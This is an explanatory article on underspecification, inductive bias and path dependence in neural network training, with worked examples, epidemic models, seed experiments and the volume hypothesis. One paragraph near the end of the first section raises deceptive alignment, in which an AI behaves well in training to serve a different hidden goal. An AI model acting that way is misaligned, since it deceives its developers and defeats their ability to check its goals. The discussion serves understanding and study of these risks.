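# Path dependence, underspecification and inductive bias in neural network training

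## What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets those weights automatically from examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them, or sentences paired with the word that comes next. The examples largely determine what the trained network does with inputs that resemble them, but rarely what it does with other inputs, for which it still returns an answer.

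Three different facts can help explain why training produced one solution rather than another. Many solutions may have fitted the examples equally well, which is underspecification. The training procedure may systematically favour some of those solutions, which is its inductive bias. Chance details of a particular run, such as the random numbers it began from, may have determined which solution it reached, which is path dependence. Researchers often mention these together, but each requires separate evidence.

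### How training works

Take a network whose job is to sort pictures into two classes. Its architecture, the layout of units and connections, determines which weights there are. Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, an essay for general readers, describes the weights as the strengths of connections between digital neurons. At the start these strengths are random and the network's labels are worthless. The training program feeds in a batch of examples and compares each output with the correct label; the gap between them, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* puts it, is the loss for that example. The program then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew a little, and moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent:

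new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, its output for an input *x* is *wx*, and its only training example is *x* = 1 with the correct answer 1. The loss is the squared error, (*w* − 1)². At *w* = 0 the slope is −2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.2. The next step moves it to 0.36, and further steps bring it closer to 1. Real networks have millions or billions of weights and use more refined optimisers (the rules that turn slopes into steps), but the principle is the same.

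The loss is calculated only from the training examples, so other inputs have no direct effect on the weights. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if their outputs differ greatly on other inputs.

Training also depends on a random number generator, which sets the starting weights and shuffles the examples. A single number, the seed, determines everything the generator produces. If training is repeated with the same seed and nothing else changed, it produces the same network, apart from rounding differences between machines. Changing the seed will almost certainly change the final weights.

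Networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, a unit might multiply its input by 2, replace any negative result with zero, and pass the result on through a connection of strength 3. A positive input *x* then contributes 6*x* to the output, and a negative input contributes nothing. If the unit multiplies by 3 first and by 2 afterwards, its contribution is the same for every input. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves every output unchanged, and a layer of 100 units can be rearranged this way in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways. To find out whether two training runs produced networks that differ in a way that matters to a user, one has to compare the networks' behaviour.

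Engineers check a network by testing it on data held back from training. Course notes from Oregon State University compare the training set to a textbook and this held-out test set to an exam. A student who has memorised the book may still fail on questions it does not contain. The standard theory, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* sets it out, assumes that training and test data come independently from the same distribution. A high test score is therefore good evidence about how the network will handle further inputs of the same sort, but it does not guarantee anything about off-distribution behaviour, meaning behaviour on inputs unlike those in its training.

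### Coloured shapes

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk on AI safety, uses an example from Cotra to illustrate the gap between what training settles and what it leaves open. Suppose every training picture shows either a blue circle, labelled class 1, or a red square, labelled class 2. After training, the model is given pictures of red circles and blue squares.

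Even if the pictures contain only colour and shape, four rules fit the training data, because each of the two new kinds of picture could go into either class. Most people who tell the story count only two rules, colour and shape.

| Rule | Blue circle (training) | Red square (training) | Blue square (new) | Red circle (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: blue is class 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shape: circles are class 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
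| Either blue or a circle is enough for class 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only blue circles are class 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All four rules score 100% both in training and on held-out data, because a test set from the same source also contains only blue circles and red squares. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this kind of situation to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. If we know only that *x* + *y* = 10, we cannot find *x* by checking the sum more carefully.

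Hubinger says the network "always" generalises by colour, while Cotra says it "usually" does, and the difference matters. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran nearly this experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together across three classes, so any one of these cues was enough for a perfect score. Then they tested the networks on drawings that mixed the cues freely and computed how often each network's labels agreed with each cue. A network that goes purely by colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because with three colours and three shapes the two rules give the same label in three of the nine combinations.

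Colour scored near 100% in all three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues tried. The other cues stayed at the chance level of 33.3% for a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer, while ResNet20, a convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. So Hubinger's claim holds up well on drawings of this kind. Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. Ethnicity had the most influence, but no cue dominated, and the three together did not account for the networks' perfect scores on pictures like those in training. The researchers suspect a further cue that nobody had labelled. Outside a toy example, then, more rules are likely to fit the training data than the experimenter has listed.

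Measurements of what networks represent internally point the same way. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, froze the weights, and tested how accurately a simple linear readout could recover each feature from the inner layers. It recovered colour almost perfectly and shape considerably less well, in some layers worse than from an untrained network. Colour was also easier to recover from the untrained network, so part of the preference was there before training. These results are evidence about what a network represents, which may differ from what decides its output. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a network whose answers follow texture, the surface pattern of an object, may still carry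 information about shape in its intermediate layers. To find out which feature decides the output in the coloured-shapes example, one has to record the label the network gives to a red circle.

Whether a network favours colour over shape depends on the data and the network. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and showed them a picture of an object with two others, one matching it in shape and one in colour. The networks' internal features placed the object closer to its shape match in 68% of cases on photographs from a psychology laboratory, and in 97% on pictures collected from the web. Colour and shape predict the label equally well in the coloured-shapes data, but nothing ensures this in ImageNet. Ritter and colleagues attribute the result partly to the statistics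 of natural images and partly to the architecture. The amount of training data can also matter. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on coloured handwritten digits shifted from using colour to using the digit's form as the number of training images grew, although colour was usually less reliable than form in their data, so this was not a choice between equally good rules.

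Scimeca and colleagues repeated their training from ten random starts and saw little variation in most cases. Ten runs could still miss a less common outcome. If one run in four went by shape, ten colour runs in a row would occur about 6% of the time, though the result does rule out anything like an even split. Ritter and colleagues found more variation among 15 networks that differed only in their seed. On the laboratory photographs, the share of shape matches averaged 62.8% with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, while accuracy on the ordinary test set was nearly identical across the networks. All 15 favoured shape, so the seed changed the strength of the preference without reversing it.

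### Setup, history and outcome

A little notation keeps these questions apart:

outcome = *A*(setup, history)

Here *A* stands for the whole training procedure, treated as a function. The setup is whatever is held fixed across the runs being compared: architecture, data, loss, optimiser and their settings. The history is whatever may differ between runs of one setup, including the random starting weights, the order of the data, earlier phases of training and anything an experimenter does to the network along the way. The outcome is the feature of the finished network being studied. This will normally be a behaviour, such as the labels the network gives to a red circle and a blue square, because the exact weights would differ with every change of seed, making the question trivial.

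A training setup is underspecified when its set of good outcomes, called the near-optimal set, contains networks that perform about equally well on the training distribution but behave differently outside it. A setup can be underspecified even if training only ever produces one of these networks.

Inductive bias concerns the distribution that the setup produces over that set. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines it in the usual textbook way, as the assumptions an algorithm uses to generalise from limited examples. These assumptions need not be written down. In practice they show up as frequencies, which can be found by training a thousand networks from different seeds and counting how many rely on colour. Some researchers, including Ritter and colleagues, also use "inductive bias" for the features a finished network relies on. In the notation above,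 reliance on those features is an outcome, and the bias belongs to the procedure that made it likely.

Path dependence concerns how the outcome of training changes with its history while the setup stays fixed. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it more broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training, including small changes to the setup. The narrower definition helps distinguish the effects of history from those of inductive bias. If two laboratories use different optimisers and get different networks, the difference may come entirely from the optimisers' different inductive biases.

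Another experiment by Scimeca and colleagues shows that the random seed is only part of a network's history. They first trained a network to classify by shape, using pictures whose labels left no other option. Then they nudged its weights and resumed training on ambiguous pictures, where colour and shape agree. After a small nudge the network continued to use shape, but after larger ones it drifted towards colour. Ordinary random starts had almost always led to colour, but a suitable starting point was enough to preserve the shape rule. One would expect this from gradient descent, because a network that already labels the ambiguous pictures correctly has hardly any loss left to reduce. Since the first phase used different data, one could legitimately count it as part of the setup. The shape-trained and random starting points would then belong to different setups, and comparing them would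 no longer test path dependence. Anyone making a claim about path dependence therefore has to specify what was held fixed.

The coloured shapes matter for AI safety because the same ambiguity can apply to a system's goals. A system may behave well throughout training because it has the goal its developers want, because it has a different goal that happened to coincide with that one, or because behaving well during training serves some other goal, which Hubinger calls deceptive alignment. If the training record fits all three explanations, good behaviour in training cannot by itself show which goal the system has.

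## Underspecification: many solutions fit the data equally well

The coloured-shapes example is small enough that one can list every rule that fits its training data. Nobody can do this for photographs or hospital records, so D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of a predictor's average loss on new data like the training data, which researchers can estimate.

### Predictive risk and the near-optimal set

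A predictor is a function *f* that returns an answer *f*(*x*) for every input *x*. Let *P* be the training distribution, from which both the training examples and the held-out test examples come, and let ℓ be the loss on one example. The predictive risk of *f* is its expected loss on a fresh example (*x*, *y*) from *P*:

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

The average loss on a large test set is an estimate of this quantity. The architecture determines a function class *F*, which contains every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights. The near-optimal set *F*\* consists of the members of *F* whose risk is close to the lowest in the class. D'Amour and colleagues leave "close" informal. With an explicit tolerance ε, the definition becomes:

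*F*\* = all *f* in *F* with *R*(*f*) ≤ (lowest risk in *F*) + ε

A setup is underspecified when *F*\* contains predictors that behave differently on inputs that *P* does not cover.

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it "can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". This definition is more useful if "can return" covers every near-optimal function the architecture can compute, not just the predictors that actual runs produce. Otherwise, a strong enough inductive bias would eliminate underspecification by definition, and we could no longer say that the bias had determined something the data left open.

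Whether a setup is underspecified depends on *P*, *F* and ε. Suppose the developers of the coloured-shapes classifier add red circles to the training data and label them class 2. The shape rule now makes mistakes, and so does the rule that assigns anything blue or circular to class 1. The colour rule and the rule that assigns only blue circles to class 1 both still fit the data, but they disagree about blue squares. The near-optimal set is therefore smaller, but the setup is still underspecified.

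If red circles make up 1% of the training pictures, the shape rule has an error rate of 1%, so it belongs to *F*\* at a tolerance of 2% but not at 0.5%. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, advise setting the tolerance wide enough that the set is likely to include the model that would do best in deployment, since a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better there. Confidence intervals for performance on new data give a rough guide. There is no universal value, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), a paper on auditing automated decisions, describes the choice as depending on the application.

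Underspecification also depends on the function class. A model that receives only the dominant colour of each picture cannot compute the shape rule, so the colour rule is the only one it can compute that fits the original blue circles and red squares.

*F*\* is a set of functions, so different weights that compute the same function count only once. Rearranging the units in a layer, for example, doesn't add a new member to the set. D'Amour and colleagues write loosely of "weight configurations" in their introduction, but their formal definition is about predictors.

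### An epidemic with two unknowns

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the definition with a standard model of an epidemic, which has few enough parameters to work through by hand. It divides a population of *N* people into the susceptible (*S*), the infected (*I*) and the recovered (*R*). Early in the outbreak, one infected person passes the disease to *b* others per day, and an infection lasts *D* days on average. The daily changes are:

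change in *S* = −*b* × *S* × *I* / *N*

change in *I* = *b* × *S* × *I* / *N* − *I* / *D*

change in *R* = *I* / *D*

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the number of infected people grows exponentially at a rate of *b* − 1/*D* per day. Counts of infected people from the early weeks therefore determine only the difference between *b* and 1/*D*. A disease that spreads and clears up quickly can produce the same early curve as one that spreads and clears up slowly.

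Suppose the counts grow at a rate of 0.1 per day in a city of a million people, starting from ten infections. The table compares two diseases that fit these counts. The cases and arithmetic are illustrative and do not come from D'Amour and colleagues.

| | *D* = 7 days | *D* = 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate *b* | 0.243 | 0.136 |
| Early growth rate *b* − 1/*D* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reproduction number *b* × *D* | 1.7 | 3.8 |
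| People infected on day 30 | about 201 | about 201 |
| Largest share infected at one time | 10% | 39% |
| Share eventually infected | 69% | 97.5% |

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one case infects while nearly everyone is still susceptible. It also determines how far the epidemic goes. Dividing the equation for *S* by the equation for *R* and solving gives *S* = *N* × e^(−*bD* × *R*/*N*). When the epidemic is over nobody is infected, so the share *z* who ever caught the disease satisfies:

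*z* = 1 − e^(−*bD* × *z*)

The solution is *z* ≈ 0.69 for a reproduction number of 1.7 and *z* ≈ 0.975 for 3.8. A health service planning for the shorter infection would expect a tenth of the city to be ill at the peak, but nearly four times as many could be.

The two curves differ slightly even in the first month, because the number of susceptible people falls at slightly different speeds, but on day 30 the predicted counts differ by less than one person. Perfect data could separate the two diseases, but any realistic reporting error would hide the difference, so both belong to the near-optimal set at any sensible tolerance. More counts from the same early weeks would hardly help. Following a few patients to see how long they stay infectious would quickly distinguish the two diseases.

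When D'Amour and colleagues fit this model by minimising its error on early data, its long-run forecast depends on the optimiser's initial parameter values. The model fits the early counts well in each case, so the fit does not reveal this dependence.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

To find out whether the same thing happens in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies scored 75.9% ± 0.11 on the ordinary validation pictures, a spread of about 55 pictures out of 50,000, so they were interchangeable by the usual standard of evaluation.

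The researchers then gave the networks stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary score does not capture. One group of tests, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to the validation pictures. On some of these tests, the networks' accuracy varied "by orders of magnitude more" than on the clean pictures, according to *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for a wider audience. All 50 networks faced the same corrupted pictures, so differences in the test images cannot explain the gaps in accuracy. An engineer who chose one of the networks by its validation score would have had almost no control over how it handled those corruptions.

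The effect persisted with a larger model and more data. The group repeated the experiment with BiT-L, a bigger network pretrained on 300 million images, and varied the seed only during fine-tuning on ImageNet. A similar pattern appeared, even though these networks shared most of their training.

The medical examples show how an average score can hide differences between models. One pipeline detected eye disease from photographs of the retina, and D'Amour and colleagues tested its models on pictures from a type of camera absent from training. Performance varied more between seeds than one would expect from the standard test. Another pipeline recognised skin conditions. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy for patients with particular skin types was less so. If a group makes up 2% of the patients, a model can lose ten percentage points of accuracy on that group and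 only 0.2 points overall. This can happen even when the training distribution includes the group, as long as the group is rare.

The group found related effects in text models and in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. In the text models, the seed affected how strongly predictions relied on correlations between gender and occupation. In the kidney models, it affected how much predictions relied on signs of the patient's physical state versus patterns in how the hospital operates. A model that relies on a hospital's routines may perform worse at a hospital with different ones.

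These experiments all detect underspecification through variation between runs, which D'Amour and colleagues call a conservative indicator. If networks that score alike on *P* behave differently elsewhere, *F*\* must contain different predictors. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence against underspecification, because changing the seed may explore only a small part of *F*\*. For example, Scimeca and colleagues' networks nearly always learned colour, although shape fitted the data just as well. Similarly, when a linear model has more weights than examples, gradient descent from zero always finds the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest weights, although infinitely many other exact fits exist.

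Underspecification is a claim about which predictors exist, so one can also prove it when every training run produces the same predictor. One only has to construct a second predictor, by any method, that matches the first on *P* and differs from it elsewhere. For the coloured shapes, a programmer could write the shape rule by hand.

### When the best-fitting predictor is itself wrong

A model can also behave badly in deployment because the training data clearly favour a predictor the developers don't want. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this structural failure from failures due to underspecification. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly in 99% of the training pictures and shape in 90%, and the developers want a classifier that goes by shape. The best-fitting predictor follows colour, because colour is more often right where the two cues conflict. The shape rule has an error rate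 of 10%, against 1% for the colour rule, so it lies far outside the near-optimal set at any reasonable tolerance.

Training more networks and choosing among them would not help these developers, since every good fit to their data does the wrong thing. To get the shape rule, they would have to change the data or the loss, and would lose nine percentage points of accuracy on the original distribution. In the original coloured-shapes example, the shape rule does not reduce accuracy, because it is already in *F*\*. The developers only need further information that favours it, such as a few labelled pictures of red circles. One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is therefore to check whether the desired behaviour can be achieved without lowering ordinary test performance.

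A failure that occurs in every training run is not necessarily structural. Structural failures generally do recur in every run, but so do underspecified failures if the training procedure strongly favours one member of *F*\*. For example, in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the agent may learn to run to the end in every training run, although going for the coin would have earned the same reward.

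A single system can have both problems. Image classifiers trained from different seeds do worse on corrupted pictures on average, and how much worse varies from seed to seed. That variation is evidence of underspecification. The average decline could come from either problem, or from blurred pictures containing less information.

### The Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew of the basic problem long before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. He imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard checks, but they explain differently how nature produced the data. Breiman partly blamed the weakness of the checks. In a simulation with seven variables, he found that standard tests did not reject a straight-line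 model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) later formalized the metaphor by defining the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a chosen reference model. If the reference is the best model in the class, this set is *F*\*. In *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, D'Amour says his group had studied the practical consequences of the Rashomon effect under the name "underspecification". Researchers in the two literatures study the same set but tend to worry about different problems. Breiman was concerned that equally good models support different explanations, which can be a problem even if all their predictions agree.

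Marx and colleagues study how the choice between near-optimal models affects individual people. They say that a prediction problem exhibits predictive multiplicity when these models give conflicting predictions for examples in the training data, and they propose two measures of it. Ambiguity is the share of examples whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share that would change if a single competing model replaced the current one.

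Their toy example has 100 points in four equal groups, at the corners of a square. The two groups on one diagonal are positive and the two on the other are negative. A linear classifier can get at most three groups right. Four classifiers do this, each getting a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%, and every point receives conflicting predictions from some pair, so the ambiguity is 100%. The conflict arises because the classifiers can only use straight lines. A small neural network could classify all 100 points correctly, and with a low tolerance the four linear classifiers would no longer count as near-optimal.

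Real data can produce conflicts nearly as striking. Marx and colleagues analysed records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that gave a different prediction for over 17% of individuals. Across all the models within that 1% margin, the choice of model affected whether 44% of individuals were classed as likely to reoffend.

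There is a limit to how large such conflicts can be. If two classifiers disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than they make errors between them. Marx and colleagues express this as a bound:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the best model) + ε

In the toy example, the error rate is 25% and the tolerance is zero, so the bound is 50%, which equals the observed discrepancy. For the COMPAS data, a discrepancy of 17% at a tolerance of 1% implies that even the best model was wrong at least 8% of the time.

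The bound also shows that a problem can be underspecified even when its measured predictive multiplicity is zero. None of the four coloured-shapes rules makes an error on the training data, so at zero tolerance their discrepancy and ambiguity, which measure multiplicity, are both zero. Yet the rules disagree about every red circle and every blue square. Counting conflicts on the training data is a sensible way to study noisy problems such as reoffending, where future defendants will resemble those in the records, but it cannot detect disagreements that appear only on new kinds of input.

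*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) varied different sources of randomness in training and found that the size of the set of near-optimal models does not reliably indicate how much those models disagree.

### Current uses of the concept

Much recent work looks for useful models in the near-optimal set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing the whole set is generally intractable, so researchers often sample from it or search it for models with a property they want, such as less discrimination between groups. If two models are equally accurate and one treats groups more equally, an organisation can hardly defend using the other on grounds of accuracy. The paper also distinguishes arbitrariness that comes from having many near-optimal models from arbitrariness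 that comes from changes in the training data or learning procedure.

Other researchers choose between models using knowledge that the data lack. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, examines curves that relate a model's prediction to one patient variable at a time. Clinicians may expect such a curve to rise or fall steadily, but a model may be just as accurate with a curve that reverses direction. Clinicians' experience then gives a reason to prefer some models over others that are equally accurate.

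Researchers who study AI agents also use the word "underspecification" differently, for requests that leave out information the agent needs. *LHAW* (2026) describes a method for creating such requests by deleting parts of complete instructions. Not every deletion works, because shortening "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users" produces a clear request for something else. An agent may fail on an incomplete request even if its training data fully determined its behaviour, so results on such requests are not evidence about the near-optimal set.

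A subtler shift in meaning occurs in work on evaluation. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, consider how often medical-imaging papers wrongly conclude that one method beats another. They represent underspecification by δ, the standard deviation of a method's score across seeds, and add it to the usual uncertainty from a finite test set:

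(total uncertainty)² = (test-set uncertainty)² + δ² for method A + δ² for method B

Sanchez and colleagues set δ at one percentage point, based on earlier studies that trained the same models repeatedly. Even with an unlimited test set, the total uncertainty is then about 1.4 points, and a method that appears to lead by one point has roughly a one in four chance of being worse. They conclude that a one-point lead is unconvincing however large the test set is, and that a lead must exceed three points to be convincing. They caution that their values of δ come from datasets of only a few hundred cases and may be too high for larger datasets.

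This is good advice for comparing methods, but δ measures how much the ordinary score varies between runs, whereas underspecification concerns models whose ordinary scores are about equal. If a seed gives a clearly worse score, its network is outside the near-optimal set. A setup can also be badly underspecified even when δ is tiny, as with the 50 ResNet-50 networks, where δ on the ordinary test was only 0.11 points.

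## Inductive bias: which of the fitting solutions training prefers

Each training run returns only one of the near-optimal solutions, and fit to the data cannot explain which one. The choice must depend on some further preference, and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that every learner needs one.

### Why a learner needs a preference

A learner that keeps every rule that fits its examples, and favours none of them, can only classify a new input by counting how many of those rules give each answer. In the coloured-shapes example, two of the four rules put a blue square in class 1 and two put it in class 2. The rules split the same way on red circles.

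A learner that considers every possible way of assigning two labels to its inputs, and gives each equal weight, can memorise its training examples but cannot generalise to new inputs. For each rule that fits the examples and puts a new input in class 1, another rule agrees with it everywhere else and puts that input in class 2. With *n* unseen inputs, 2ⁿ rules fit the examples, and exactly half of them put any given unseen input in class 1. Further examples reduce the number of unseen inputs, but the remaining rules are still evenly split on each one that is left.

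Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and DesJardins, 1995). Gordon and DesJardins broaden the term to any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner defines or selects. They distinguish representational bias, which concerns the hypotheses a learner can express, from procedural bias, which concerns how it searches among them. A neural network has both, because its architecture fixes the function class *F* and its training procedure searches that class.

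### Three uses of the term

In symbols, the inductive bias of a setup is a distribution over the near-optimal set, with the history varying as it ordinarily does:

*B*(*f*) = probability that a run returns *f*, given that it returns some member of *F*\*

D'Amour and colleagues, like Ritter and colleagues, use "inductive bias" to mean something a finished predictor "encodes". In that sense, the 50 ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour's group trained could each have a different inductive bias, whereas under the definition above they all share one.

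Engineers also use the term for an assumption they build in on purpose. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, because its designers assumed that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. An assumption like this normally affects *B*, but *B* also reflects preferences that nobody intended, such as the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues measured.

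### Where the preference comes from

The architecture determines both which functions a network can compute and how many weight settings compute each one. In a plain feed-forward network, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Such a network can reproduce a convolution by giving many connections exactly the same strength, but very few of its weight settings do this, so training is unlikely to find one by chance.

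Starting weights are a second source of inductive bias. The distribution they are drawn from is part of the setup, while the particular draw is part of the run's history. The scale of that distribution can affect how well the trained network does on new data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s, using only 16 pictures. The networks averaged 83.6% on test pictures when the starting weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 96.3% with the usual scaling, which makes the weights smaller in layers with more inputs. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network labels all 16 pictures correctly, its loss is tiny and gradient descent almost stops. From smaller weights, training continues for longer and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training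 pictures.

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether good starting weights can make up for an unsuitable architecture. They compared feed-forward networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs (which read an input piece by piece and keep a running memory) and transformers (which relate all the pieces to one another at once). For each architecture they used meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find starting weights from which one step of training is enough to learn a new task of the same kind. They meta-trained 430 models. For comparison, they also used ordinary training on the same architectures, starting from random weights and running for up to 200 steps.

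One task used 16 objects that differed in colour, shape, size and pattern. A hidden rule labelled each object true or false, and the network saw only a few of the labels. Five different examples leave 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to label the other eleven objects, so success depends heavily on inductive bias. With five examples, accuracy after ordinary training was between 63.5% and 73.4%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were shown as pictures or as strings of bits. After meta-learning, the range was 82.3% to 85.8%, so the architectures performed better and more similarly.

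A harder task was to recognise 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each, in alphabets new to the networks. Random guessing would score 5%.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned on all 30 training alphabets | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
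| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

The transformer went from near chance to well above an ordinarily trained convolutional network. But architecture still mattered. The LSTM still performed poorly, and when the practice alphabets came only from the ancient group, the transformer lost 34 points while the convolutional network lost five. In a third task, modular arithmetic, every architecture failed badly when the practice divisors went up to 20 and the test divisors were larger.

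Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights. But their method also learned the size and direction of the training step, so it does not isolate the effect of starting weights as cleanly as the paper's title suggests. The learned starting weights also carry information from thousands of practice tasks, which ordinary random weights lack. The experiment is good evidence of how much bias starting weights can supply, but weaker evidence of how much they supply in ordinary training.

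The optimiser can also influence which solution training finds. Suppose a straight line can separate two classes of points, so that infinitely many lines fit the data. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 (cited by Peleg and Hein) that gradient descent with a standard classification loss approaches the line with the widest margin, the one furthest from the nearest training point. As the weights grow, the loss on each correctly classified point shrinks exponentially with its distance from the line. The nearest points therefore come to account for almost all the remaining loss, and further steps mainly move the line away from them. Researchers call this implicit regularisation because the loss has no explicit term for the margin.

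Explicit regularisation is a preference that engineers write into the loss. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours the network with smaller weights when two fit equally well. One source of bias can sometimes replace another. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) discusses 2022 work in which Geiping and colleagues removed the random choice of batches from gradient descent and got comparable performance by adding explicit regularisation.

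The data can favour one fitting rule over another without excluding either. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Qin and colleagues varied the grammatical complexity of the sentences in language models' training data. The mix determined whether the models learned superficial shortcuts or rules based on sentence structure. Adding examples that fit two rules leaves both in the near-optimal set but can change how often training arrives at each.

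### The volume account

A network's architecture and the way its starting weights are drawn determine what it is likely to compute before training. On the volume account, these initial odds explain most of training's preference among fitting solutions. Suppose that of every 1,000 weight settings that fit the coloured shapes, 900 compute the colour rule and 100 compute the shape rule. Picking fitting settings at random would return the colour rule 90% of the time, and on the volume account gradient descent does roughly the same. If gradient descent instead returned the colour rule in 99% of runs, the optimiser would have added a further bias.

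Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for real networks. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.) They trained a network a million times, each time from fresh starting weights, on 10,000 handwritten digits labelled odd or even, until it made no training errors. They identified each trained network by the labels it gave to 100 test pictures. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions by this definition, all compatible with the training data. The share of runs that ended in a given function estimates its probability under SGD.

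Mingard and colleagues then needed the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights would produce the same function. In principle, they could draw weights from the starting distribution, discard every network that made a training error, and count how often each function appeared among the rest. But a random network would almost never label all 10,000 training pictures correctly, so they used a Gaussian process instead. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network, on any set of inputs, follow a joint normal distribution with known formulas for its averages and correlations. They could therefore fix the outputs on the training pictures at their correct values and draw the outputs on the test pictures from the resulting conditional distribution. This method only approximates the actual network, which had 1,024 units per layer.

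The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each set. Their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average probability across all possible functions was 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.61% for random drawing and 1.88% for gradient descent, so gradient descent had no advantage here.

Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement, though not always as tight, with pictures of clothing, film reviews and radio measurements of the ionosphere, and with several architectures and optimisers. When they added max-pooling to the architecture, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region of a picture, the most accurate function became more probable under both random drawing and training. Changing the optimiser or the batch size had smaller effects. They conclude that the main source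 of the preference exists before training starts.

Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that gradient descent closely matched random sampling in networks that learn true-or-false functions, though it also found possible signs that the two sometimes diverge. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated volumes of parameter space in a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among the parameter settings with no training errors, those that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy.

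### What gradient descent adds

Chiang and colleagues, who named the volume hypothesis in 2022, tested it with a method they called Guess and Check. They drew random weights until a network fit the training data, and found that it did about as well on test data as one trained by gradient descent.

Peleg and Hein traced this result to the starting weights. When they drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, guessing had an average accuracy of 82.8%, close to the 83.6% for gradient descent. The usual scaling raised gradient descent to 96.3% but barely changed guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number does not change the labels these networks predict. Widening the networks helped gradient descent but not guessing, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Adding layers harmed both about equally,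 so they attribute that effect to the architecture.

Random guessing takes too much computation for larger training sets. A function that assigns one of two labels at random to each example fits 32 examples about once in four billion tries, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples.

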